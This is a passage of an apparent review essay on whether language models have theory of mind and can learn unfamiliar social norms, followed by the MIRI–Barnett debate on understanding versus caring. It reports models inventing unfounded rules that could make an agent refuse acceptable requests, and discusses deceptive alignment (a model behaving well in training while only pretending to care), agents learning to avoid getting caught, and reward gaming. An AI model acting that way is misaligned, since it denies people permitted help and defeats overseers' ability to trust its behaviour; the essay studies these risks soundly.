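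*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) showed that small changes to the stories could reverse this result. In one version the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5 still tended to answer that she expected chocolate. Ullman argued that researchers should assume by default that a model lacks theory of mind, and that such failures should count for more than a high average score.

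The failure may have had less to do with beliefs than it seemed. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag stories one step at a time to find out where models went wrong. The models often missed the common-sense point that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. This is a gap in knowledge about seeing, but a model with this gap will still mispredict what people do.

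In 2024, Kosinski published a larger study that tested 11 models on 40 new tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks by hand, so that models could not have memorised them. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

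In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT models and Meta's LLaMA2 with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests, including irony and hints. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* notes that GPT-4 did worse than people only on faux pas. Suppose a colleague tells Priya, who designed the new logo, that it is hideous. Recognising the faux pas requires inferring that the colleague didn't know she had designed it. GPT-4 could make such inferences but was reluctant to commit to them. LLaMA2 did better than people on this test, but further experiments suggested that it was biased towards saying that speakers didn't know, so its higher score was not evidence of better understanding.

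GPT-4 could also follow long chains of beliefs about beliefs. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026), it matched adults overall and beat them on sixth-order questions. But GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and newer models have replaced everything tested in these early studies, so GPT-3.5's mistakes are weak evidence about current models. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), the later models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors when inferring a character's beliefs from what she had seen.

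### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models are much better than ordinary ones at mathematics. To find out whether they also reason better about minds, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared five of them with four ordinary models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. HiToM has stories with up to four nested beliefs and characters who deceive one another. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers desires, emotions and intentions as well as beliefs. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models:

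| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 74.7 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

The reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on ToMBench, worse on ToMATO, and had mixed results on HiToM. When Gong and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its HiToM score fell from 84 to 69 per cent. They suggest that long reasoning about minds goes wrong because, unlike a mathematical proof, it has few intermediate steps that a model can check.

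The limit on output length may be a simpler explanation. Gong and colleagues limited each output to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) where they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so many of them may be answers that were cut off. This would also explain why some models improved when the researchers stopped their reasoning early and made them answer. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 48 to 71 per cent with a 1,500-token limit on its reasoning.

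The format of the questions also affected scores. DeepSeek-R1's HiToM score rose from 55 to 69 per cent when Gong and colleagues removed the list of possible answers. When they could see the list, reasoning models often searched for reasons to pick one of the options instead of working through the story. If the format alone can change a score by 14 points, a low score on one test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. All nine models also have successors, which may score differently.

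### Answering a question and acting on the answer

An agent on a shared drive needs functional theory of mind, which means using what it infers about another's mental state to choose its own actions. It rarely has to answer questions about what Priya believes. Steele and colleagues cite an argument by Matthew Riemer and others that the usual tests rely on a self-consistency that language models lack. If so, a model could correctly say what Priya believes and then act without taking it into account.

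*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ability to reason about mental states with their ability to act on that reasoning by giving them the same tasks as questions and as goals. In a simple example from the study's instructions, the question version would begin with a story in which Olivia and a laptop are in the break room, Olivia leaves for the cafeteria, and someone then moves the laptop to the reception. The model would have to say where Olivia is, where the laptop is and where Olivia believes the laptop is.

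In the action version, the model's goal is to make those three facts true by moving people and objects between rooms. It should put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and only then move the laptop to the reception. If it moves the laptop before she leaves, she sees the move and doesn't form the false belief. The model therefore has to plan who will see what, whereas answering the questions only requires tracking who saw what. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals, and a move that achieves one can undo another.

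Six models attempted 600 tasks in both forms. Forty people attempted the action version, with 15 tasks each. These are the approximate success rates on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| | All questions right | Goal achieved by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
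| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions but achieved well under half as many goals as GPT-5. Some of its difficulty may have been with planning in general. But models did much better on tasks in which everyone should end up with true beliefs, which also require planning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false-belief goal were about a sixth of the odds with a true-belief goal. General difficulty with planning can't explain all of that difference, unless hiding something simply takes more moves than showing it.

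GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions, but not on the same tasks. It got at least one question wrong in 102 cases, and in 74 of these it still achieved the goal when it had to act. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that models with more agent training may handle a task better when it looks like an agent's task. A test made only of questions would have overestimated Gemini's ability to act and underestimated GPT-5's on many tasks.

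GPT-5 was the only model to beat people, although the comparison is rough. The models worked in text, but people dragged pictures around a screen because participants in a pilot study had done unexpectedly badly with text. Slater and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed two simple practice tasks. The characters in both versions went wherever they were told, which real colleagues don't always do.

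GPT-5 came out less than a year after Claude 3.5 Haiku, which achieved none of the false-belief goals. Haiku was a small model, so time doesn't explain all of the difference between them, but that difference is a reason not to treat the low scores in the table as limits on today's models. The newest models in the table date from August and September 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

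### Knowing what to ask

An agent may have to find out what someone believes before it can act on those beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get another player to choose a particular one of three proposals by telling them some of the facts. The other player is a program that always chooses the proposal that best matches its preferences, given the information it has, and truthfully answers questions about both.

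In one round, the persuader has to get the program to choose proposal A, but the program prefers C. The program rates fast development negatively, so the persuader can win by revealing that A would slow development down and C would speed it up. If the persuader also reveals B's good points, the program chooses B. Persuaders can't lie, and they lose if they reveal everything, so they need to know the program's preferences and what information it lacks.

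Moore and colleagues compared 124 people with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. In half of the games, the screen showed what the program knew and wanted. With this information, o1-preview won 78 per cent of its games and people won 22 per cent of theirs. Without it, people won 29 per cent and o1-preview won 18 per cent, which was not significantly better than the researchers' chance level of 10 per cent.

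The model lost mainly because it didn't ask. It revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, while people revealed about 0.5 and asked more questions. Moore and colleagues conclude that language models don't model others the way people do. But when they made o1-preview choose at each turn between asking and revealing, it won 80 per cent of 20 games, about the same share as when it could see the answers. So it could evidently use the program's beliefs and wishes once it knew them. This resembles the difference between prompted and spontaneous theory of mind, though hinting that asking might help was not enough. An office agent with the same weakness might archive Priya's renders without asking whether she was about to use them.

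OpenAI has long since replaced o1-preview. The result identifies a type of failure to look for in newer models, but they are not known to share it. The human scores are also odd, because people did no better when they could see the program's information and preferences, and some never won a game. This suggests that many had trouble with the instructions.

### Predicting an opponent who predicts you

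Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used games in which the other side also adapts. In the inspection game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. As in matching pennies, each side gains by predicting the other. The models and 67 people played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that accounted for how its choices would affect the employee's next move.

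GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. Three older models earned much less, but all three improved when the researchers had them predict the employer's choice in each round and then used the best response to that prediction. This raised GPT-4.1's average payoff per round from 18.5 to 27.8, about the same as people's.

The older models did better, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than guessing and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse, yet their payoffs also rose, from 18.0 to 25.1 and from 14.2 to 22.4. Players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so these two models may have gained by becoming harder to predict rather than by understanding the employer.

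A second game, rock-paper-scissors, gave better evidence that GPT-5 was modelling its opponent. GPT-5 played against three programs: one that did not model the player, one that predicted the player's moves, and one that expected the player to be predicting it. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each program, and it outperformed the 184 people who also played the game. The results date from August to October 2025, so they also describe models that have since been replaced.

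### What the tests measure

Sceptics think models pass theory-of-mind tests by matching patterns in their training text, which includes many versions of the Sally-Anne story. Testing a model on new stories makes it unlikely that it remembers the answers, but it could still use a general shortcut. Moore and colleagues point out that one can predict where Sally will look just by associating people with the places where they last saw things.

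Researchers who study animals have dealt with this problem for decades. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to Kosinski, recommend following their example by ruling out alternatives such as associative learning and building a case from several kinds of evidence. They accept that there may be no good reason always to prefer the simpler explanation of a behaviour, but think ignoring it is also a mistake.

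Slater and colleagues offer another reason for doubt, which is that the success rates of the models they tested varied more than people's did between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. This might mean that the models rely on associations with particular words. However, GPT-5's success rate on false-belief tasks typically varied by only about four percentage points, compared with two for people. Each setting had 88 of these tasks, so chance could produce differences of that size.

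The opposing argument is that people take shortcuts too. In MindGames, people asked for everything the program knew and wanted in about 40 per cent of games, whether or not the answers were already on the screen. They seem to have followed a habit that usually works in conversation, and nobody concludes from this that they lack theory of mind. On this view, having theory of mind means succeeding across a wide range of situations, by whatever method. This fits Dennett's account of belief, in which a system's behaviour settles whether it has beliefs.

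The argument is a good reply to the view that using any shortcut disqualifies a model. It is a weaker defence of the early tests, because passing two kinds of story does not show success across a wide range of situations, and the transparent bag was an easy case that those stories did not cover. The 2025 and 2026 studies test a wider range, and GPT-5's results in them are harder to explain by any single shortcut.

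The two sides also disagree about how much a rare failure matters. That depends on what the test is for. One strange mistake in a hundred shouldn't count for much when testing whether a model has the ability at all, since people make strange mistakes too. Ullman's rule is more sensible for deciding whether to let an agent delete files unsupervised, because a single mistake can do serious damage and many copies of the agent may make the same one.

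### Looking inside the models

Povinelli's problem arises when researchers can observe only behaviour. With a language model, they can also examine and change its internal workings. Steele and colleagues did this with short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They varied the order of the sentences and mentioned two colours, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour or the only one.

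In one experiment, researchers had a model read that Anna believes the cup is blue. They then replaced a small part of its internal activity with the same part from a run in which the colour was red. The model now answered that Anna thinks the cup is red, so this part holds the colour. But the replacement changed answers about the real cup almost as reliably, so this part doesn't record whether the colour is Anna's belief or a fact.

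Whether the model reports Anna's belief or reality depends on a different part of its activity, at the point where the question comes. When Steele and colleagues changed that part, the model switched between the two without picking up a colour from the other run. In other texts, the model had to work out Anna's belief from what she saw, and changing whom she had seen painting the cup changed the answer in 99 per cent of cases.

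The model keeps a character's belief separate from the facts, and researchers can control which one it reports. This is good evidence against pure memorisation, but weaker evidence of a special ability to understand minds. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same mechanism tracks what is true in a story or was true in the past, so it may be a general way of handling statements that aren't about the present, real world. They take no position on whether the model itself has beliefs.

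*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found related evidence in two small models that process video. The videos showed characters moving between rooms, where a closed door could stop a character from seeing what happened next. The researchers could read from the models' internal activity whether a statement matched what a character believed. When they strengthened this signal, the models scored higher on questions about beliefs. The models therefore contained useful information that they weren't fully using, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that a model failed to represent the belief.

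Neither study shows that a model would use the beliefs it represents to decide what to do, since the models only had to say what a character believed or what was true. Both studied fairly small models whose parameters are public. OpenAI doesn't publish the parameters of GPT-5, the model that did best at acting on beliefs, so outside researchers can't run the same experiments on it.

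## Whether current models can learn an unfamiliar norm

An agent that knows what Priya believes may still not know what her office permits. To learn a custom like the one about named folders at the firm's second branch, it needs what Gillian Hadfield calls normative competence. Two 2026 studies used invented norms to test this ability in language models, because a model that follows a familiar norm may only be repeating its training data.

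### What models know about familiar norms

Models are good at predicting how appropriate people find everyday behaviour. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 555 Americans who had rated how appropriate it is to do things like laugh at a job interview or read in church. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average rating than any participant's ratings were. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than 96 to 99 per cent of the participants.

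The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers asked each model to predict the average rating and combined five of its answers, whereas people gave their own opinions. Strimling and colleagues reply that an opinion about what is appropriate is largely an estimate of what other people think. The models also made some strange mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted that Americans would rate waving to a friend in one's own room 3 on a scale from 0 to 9, but they rated it nearly 8. Different models tended to make similar errors, so using a second model to check the first would catch fewer of them than one might hope.

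Models often fail to act on norms they know. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in 550 simulated scenes where a model could reach a goal with or without breaking a familiar norm. For example, a model might have to cross a road near a crosswalk that the instructions don't mention. The models reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. They complied more often when the prompt named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and most often when it stated the rule.

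The researchers also found that a plain description of the relevant things in the scene helped Gemini 3 Pro more than five general norms retrieved from a database of 150,000 entries. Gemini's main difficulty was therefore probably noticing that a norm applied. Similarly, a model may reason well about beliefs only when something prompts it to. The models may also have treated the scenes as puzzles, because jumping a queue in a simulation doesn't bother any real person.

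### A café with a hidden rule

*NormGym* tests whether a model can learn an unfamiliar norm. The model controls a newcomer in a café drawn as a grid, and at each step it moves one square or waits. It has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. Simple programs control five to nine other agents, nearly all of which follow a hidden norm. The model is told that a social norm may apply, but not what it is. When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears on it for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals.

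The 50 norms fall into four families. Access norms restrict where agents may go, for instance by requiring everyone to leave through the left door. Procedure norms restrict how or when agents move, for instance by allowing movement only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms set the shape of a queue, such as one that bends left at the counter. Allocation norms divide things up among agents, such as one door for those in orange shirts and another for those in green.

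The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, and at each one the model writes down its best guess. The researchers then fix the last guess and start six new episodes, three in the café and three in another setting, such as a library. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm, which means an agent can't comply by luck. Joint success requires reaching both goals without a single violation. These are the percentages in the café:

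| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best person on each of 25 norms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned it. Opus 5's score fell only to 51.3 per cent in unfamiliar settings, so the models had learned more than a route through one café. Four small open models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the café. The weaker models also made the other agents take longer to reach their goals.

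The human figure reflects the best result on each norm, not the average. Fifty people tried two norms each, so about four people attempted each of the 25 norms. If each person had a 41 per cent chance of mastering a norm, at least one of the four would succeed about 88 per cent of the time. The result shows that people can learn most of these norms, but it doesn't show that a typical person does better than Opus 5.

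### Learning mainly from one's own penalties

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms and receiving penalties. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after they saw others comply.

In one run, Sol had wrongly concluded by step 40 that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves, and no red cross appeared. Every violation in this café gets a cross, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the guess. Sol hadn't been told that every violation is punished, but even if only one in ten were, the chance of 173 going unpunished would be about one in 80 million. Sol kept its guess until step 96, when it was penalized for one of its own moves.

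An office agent with this weakness might conclude from one curt reply that it must never write to the video team, and keep believing this even while seeing dozens of colleagues write to the team every day.

The way the test presents evidence may explain part of the weakness. In *NormGym*'s prompts, the newcomer's own penalties appear in words and go into its written memory. Another agent's penalty appears only as a red cross in the current picture, and the memory doesn't include it unless the model mentioned it in its own reasoning. A model that handles text better than pictures would learn mostly from its own mistakes. People using the same interface reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on others' violations and their own, but a person can remember a cross from twenty steps ago. Repeating the test with everyone's penalties written out would show how much the presentation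 matters.

The models also invented rules. Another model classified 43 per cent of the statements in Opus 5's final guesses as having no basis in the norm. When the norm was that a queue had to bend left, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. Extra rules like these may do little harm in a café, but they could lead an office agent to refuse acceptable requests.

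### Trying to train the ability

The researchers also tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn norms, using 33 of the norms for training and the other 17 for testing. Training worked best when it combined practice in choosing permitted actions with practice in judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. Joint success rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent, or seven of 51 test episodes.

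The model improved much more at the exercises themselves. Under norms it hadn't trained on, it judged moves correctly 84 per cent of the time, up from 53 per cent, where guessing would give 50. It could often tell from a record of events whether a move was a violation, but it rarely learned a norm and followed it while pursuing its own task. It still learned almost nothing from watching others. This is weak evidence about larger models, which might benefit more from the same training.

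Reinforcement learning from scratch failed in a different way. For each norm, the researchers trained new networks with no knowledge of language for a million steps. Networks trained without penalties nearly always finished the task in the familiar café. When violations and collisions were penalised, the networks largely learned to avoid penalties by not doing the task. They spent more than half of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of test episodes they only waited. Their joint success was 8 or 13 per cent, depending on the type of network.

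### A debate with a hidden rule

*Reading the Room* places a newcomer, Gemma-3 4B, in a group of language models that answer exam questions and revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning. Two of the others, both GPT-5 nano, follow a hidden rule about how to write. The 48 rules tested include adding a star emoji, ending with the invented word "klomble" and writing "drendal" instead of "and". If the newcomer's message breaks the rule, these two reply only "No response." The newcomer is a small model, and its answers improve when it can read the others' reasoning. It mostly watches at first and takes part more often over the course of 50 questions.

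The newcomer didn't learn the rule from its memory of the last ten discussions, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. This may be partly because they instructed the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart a discussion if the others wouldn't engage, but didn't mention that a hidden rule might exist.

The researchers then added modules that use a second language model to rewrite the newcomer's message before it is sent. The simplest, Direct Edit, makes the message resemble those in past discussions. Infer + Edit first describes the rule in a sentence or two and then applies it. The Contrastive module compares the other agents' messages with the newcomer's messages that they refused to answer. The Theory of Mind module estimates what each other agent believes the rule is and whether that agent is enforcing it.

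All four modules helped, but none was reliable. Direct Edit did best and followed the rule about 61 per cent of the time. Results also depended on the model inside the module, with Gemma 4 31B averaging 69 per cent and Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano about 35. Adding a symbol or a fixed phrase was fairly easy, but the success rate was only 17 per cent when the rule required using a word an exact number of times. Some of these failures were probably in carrying out the rule rather than learning it, because a language model can miscount even when told the rule.

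Direct Edit doesn't represent anyone's beliefs, so its success suggests that an agent can learn to follow this kind of norm without a theory of mind, as Köster and colleagues' berry-eating agents did. In a smaller comparison on six rules, the researchers had the Theory of Mind module also consider what the others thought about the newcomer. This raised its success rate only from 20 to 21 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. But these rules concern the surface of a text, so matching patterns can be enough to learn them. In an office, an agent may have to work out what a colleague is annoyed about to learn from a curt reply.

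### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Direct Edit's success looks less like learning a norm when the other agents also have their own habits. The researchers gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced, such as always using a certain symbol. In one case, the rule was to include a lightning emoji, but the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In general, the better a module followed the rule, the more habits it copied. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which are meant to take refusals into account, copied somewhat less.

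The instructions for Direct Edit are to make the message "consistent with the communication patterns observed", so a model that copies every habit is following them. This defense doesn't apply to the Contrastive module, where the instructions are to find the simplest rule that explains the difference between the two sets of messages.

Children do something similar, which psychologists call over-imitation. A child who sees an adult tap a box before opening it may tap it too, although the tap does nothing. According to *Reading the Room*, children often copy such actions because they take them to be norms. Copying steps that seem pointless can be wise, as it is for a cook preparing bitter manioc. It also made sense for the newcomer in the debate, since an unnecessary star did it no harm and might have been the rule. But a newcomer that copies everything never learns from its own messages which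 parts it could have left out.

In 2016, Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found that preschoolers copied less when they had to give something up to do it. To test whether models do the same, the debate researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. The newcomer and its modules knew about the limit. With Gemma 4 31B, previously the best model, the newcomer's accuracy on the exam questions and its success at following the rule both fell by more than half. The researchers conclude that the modules kept copying the habits even though the word limit left too little room for them.

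The comparison with children is loose, because no child took this test and a word limit is a very different burden from the ones children face. The fall in scores is still a bad sign, since dropping the sonnet would have left more room for both the answer and the rule.

### Why the two studies differ on imitation

*NormGym* reports more favourable results on imitation. The researchers took eight norms that Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody punished, such as pausing after every move. Sol still scored perfectly on six and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which forbade using a particular door. In one of these, it interpreted the pauses as a rule about queueing and giving way.

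The choice of norms made this an easy test. Sol had already shown that it could learn all eight, and an irrelevant habit would probably cause more confusion with a norm that was hard for it. Sol is also a much stronger model than the ones in the debate modules.

The sanctions in the café are also easier to interpret. A red cross appears right after a single move, so there is little doubt about the cause. In the debate, "No response." follows a whole message, which could have broken a rule in many ways. The office is more like the debate in this respect, because an agent may have done a dozen things on the morning a colleague withdraws its access.

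The studies differ in all these ways at once, so they don't show which difference matters most. Running Sol in the debate would be a simple first step toward finding out. Opus 5 came up with many unfounded rules, so it would be premature to assume that only small models have the problem.

### How the tests differ from real communities

Real norms are often harder to learn than the ones in these studies. Each test community has a norm that never changes, and its members punish violations openly and immediately. In a real workplace, a colleague may wait a week before complaining about a violation, or may reply curtly only because she slept badly.

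The communities are also artificial. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that shared expectations distinguish a norm from regular behaviour, and that research on groups of language models has largely failed to measure them. The programs in the café don't expect anything of one another, so on this definition the newcomer is learning a rule with penalties. This matters less for testing a newcomer than for studying how norms arise, because a newcomer has to rely on others' behaviour and reactions whether or not they share expectations.

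In other ways, the tests are harder than office work. The norms are invented, so a model can't rely on background knowledge. By contrast, the custom about named folders resembles ordinary respect for other people's property, so a model might guess it after a single complaint. The newcomers also can't get an explanation. In the café they can only move or wait, and in the debate the others refuse to discuss anything until the newcomer follows the rule. An office agent could ask a colleague why she had withdrawn its access. The score of 55.3 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often Opus 5 would respect the customs of a real workplace, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

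Hadfield co-wrote both studies, and their results fit her argument that AI systems need a normative competence they don't yet have. The studies do report some results in the models' favor, such as Sol's success with six of the eight distracting habits. But the results depend on small decisions, such as whether the prompt puts other agents' penalties into words, and researchers who doubt her theory might have made them differently.

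## Whether understanding people makes an agent treat them well

An agent that has learned what its colleagues object to could still do it whenever nobody is likely to notice. Whether it does depends on how much weight it gives their interests or norms. People disagree about whether understanding others better leads an agent to give their interests or norms more weight, or at least makes it easier to build an agent that does.

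### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, wrote the 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" in reply to an argument that advanced AI will be safe if people simply tell it to be friendly. According to this argument, an AI that can't understand the instruction is too stupid to be dangerous, and an AI that understands it will do what people meant. Bensinger answered that an AI could understand the instruction perfectly and have no reason to act on it. The orthogonality thesis implies that such an AI is possible.

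Bensinger also argued that the understanding would come too late. Programmers have to give the first version of a system its goals when neither they nor the system knows much about human values. The system may later become intelligent enough to see exactly what they meant, and even that they would regret what they wrote. But it will still follow the goals it already has, which give it no reason to adopt the ones the programmers intended. Telling the first version to adopt the right values once it understands them doesn't help, because the programmers would have to specify in advance what counts as the right values.

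MIRI researchers later made a similar point about evolution. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to children, but people who learn this don't stop using contraception. Understanding the process that shaped them doesn't change their aims.

### Barnett's challenge to MIRI

Ten years after Bensinger's essay, GPT-4 could answer most everyday moral questions sensibly. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment is easier than they had believed.

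Barnett's argument concerns what MIRI called value identification, which means specifying a function that says how good any outcome is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had illustrated the difficulty with a story in which a person wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The person also wanted her alive and unhurt, and a complete wish would have to include many more such details. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 supplies most of them unasked, and that developers could ask a model like it to rate outcomes and use its answers as the function. He considers this more than understanding, because a system could understand human values and still lie about them or say nothing.

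Yudkowsky and two colleagues, Bensinger and Nate Soares, replied in the comments on Barnett's post. Yudkowsky said he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting human values into its preferences, and that the complexity of those values mattered because there was more to get right. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Soares pointed out that the summary of his earlier paper had warned that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them.

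In another reply, a critic mocked the idea that a short program could now solve the problem by asking GPT what is good, saying that a program that called a random phone number and asked whoever answered would be just as short. An opponent objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking.

The most useful exchange in the thread was about why it might be harder to train an AI to care than to know. A commenter on MIRI's side argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. If it reasons badly about psychology, its predictions fail, and the same bad reasoning will probably hurt its work in economics or biology. But an AI that gives no weight to human welfare can still predict well in all these fields. A critic answered that developers choose what to reward, so they can penalise bad conduct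 just as they penalise bad predictions.

The reply to this used the example of an AI that developers train to produce diamonds. Suppose its goal is to calculate digits of pi, but it believes that producing diamonds for now will help it do so later. It will behave just like an AI whose goal is to produce diamonds, so training will reward both equally.

### What each side concedes

The two sides agree on more than the tone of the thread suggests. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people or that MIRI expected AI not to understand them. He added in the comments that he had avoided arguing that alignment is easy. He thinks the unsolved "hard part" is probably inner alignment, getting a system to adopt the goal its developers intended. A year later he said he had worded the post carelessly.

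Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early. He also wrote in the comments that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment. In another comment, MIRI's side called language models slightly good news because they might do some of their thinking in readable sentences, but called deep learning as a whole very bad news because nobody can easily see how a trained network works.

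Barnett's argument weakens Bensinger's point about timing. A language model learns a lot about human values from text before developers train it to behave in a particular way, so the developers can refer to ideas it already has. As one commenter noted, the model that scores answers during training usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it has this knowledge too. But the diamond example is still a problem, because a model could behave well in training whether it cares about people or only pretends to.

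Soares also doubts that everyday moral judgement is enough to guide a superintelligence. He predicted that a model trained only on pre-1991 text would not come up with the indirect methods that alignment researchers have since proposed for deciding what such a system should do. Researchers could test this, although a failure would show a lack of originality as much as a lack of moral understanding.

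### People who understand without caring

Psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include a lack of remorse and little concern for others, is the usual human example of understanding without caring. In 1996, the psychologist James Blair and colleagues gave 25 psychopathic prisoners and 25 other prisoners stories in which characters joke, lie or bluff, and asked why the characters said what they did. The two groups did about equally well. A year later, Blair and colleagues measured prisoners' skin responses to pictures. The psychopathic prisoners responded less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures.

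Later research makes the contrast less clear. In 2018, Lindsey Drayton and colleagues showed 106 male prisoners a figure in a room with dots on the walls. Most people are slower to count the dots they can see if the figure sees a different number, because they take in its view without meaning to. The figure's view affected the more psychopathic prisoners less, though they could work it out when asked. A 2023 meta-analysis by Song and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits did somewhat worse on theory-of-mind tasks overall.

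The research suggests that a person can work out what others think, at least when asked, and still be less moved than most people by their distress. Psychopathy isn't perfect understanding with no concern at all, though. The research also doesn't indicate how likely an AI system is to be like this, because developers choose what to reward in training and nobody chose the rewards in the prisoners' upbringing that way.

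Understanding might still produce concern in most people. Psychologists have tested this by telling participants to imagine how a suffering person feels. A 2020 meta-analysis by William McAuliffe and colleagues found that these instructions did not significantly increase concern compared with no instructions, while telling participants to stay objective reduced it. Most people seem to feel concern by default when they learn that someone is suffering, but an AI system might not.

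### A separate source of concern

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks concern for others needs its own mechanism. In his account, one part of the brain learns a model of the world, including the people in it, while an older, mostly innate part issues rewards and penalties. A learner could have an excellent model of another person and still be indifferent to their distress if the innate part didn't respond to thoughts of it.

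The innate part can't contain a concept of Priya, since nobody is born knowing her. Byrnes suggested in 2024 that thinking about another person's pain briefly triggers a weak version of one's own reaction to pain, which innate circuits can detect. The circuits make the thought unpleasant if the person is a friend, which produces compassion, but they can make it rewarding if the person is an enemy, which produces spite. On this account, understanding someone supports compassion and spite equally well.

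According to Byrnes, the rewards that developers usually give AI systems depend only on what a system does and what happens as a result. He expects such rewards to teach a capable agent to avoid getting caught. The rewards behind human social motives also depend on what a person is thinking. For example, many people wouldn't enjoy being admired for something they hadn't done, even if nobody could ever find out. Byrnes thinks designers of brain-like AI may need to build in something similar.

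His account of the brain is a hypothesis, and language models may not need an equivalent. They learn from text by people who mostly care about others, and developers then reward considerate answers, so a model might acquire some concern without a special mechanism. But that reward still depends on what observers see, as did the reward that led the robot hand to merely look as if it held a ball.

### Commitment and conformity

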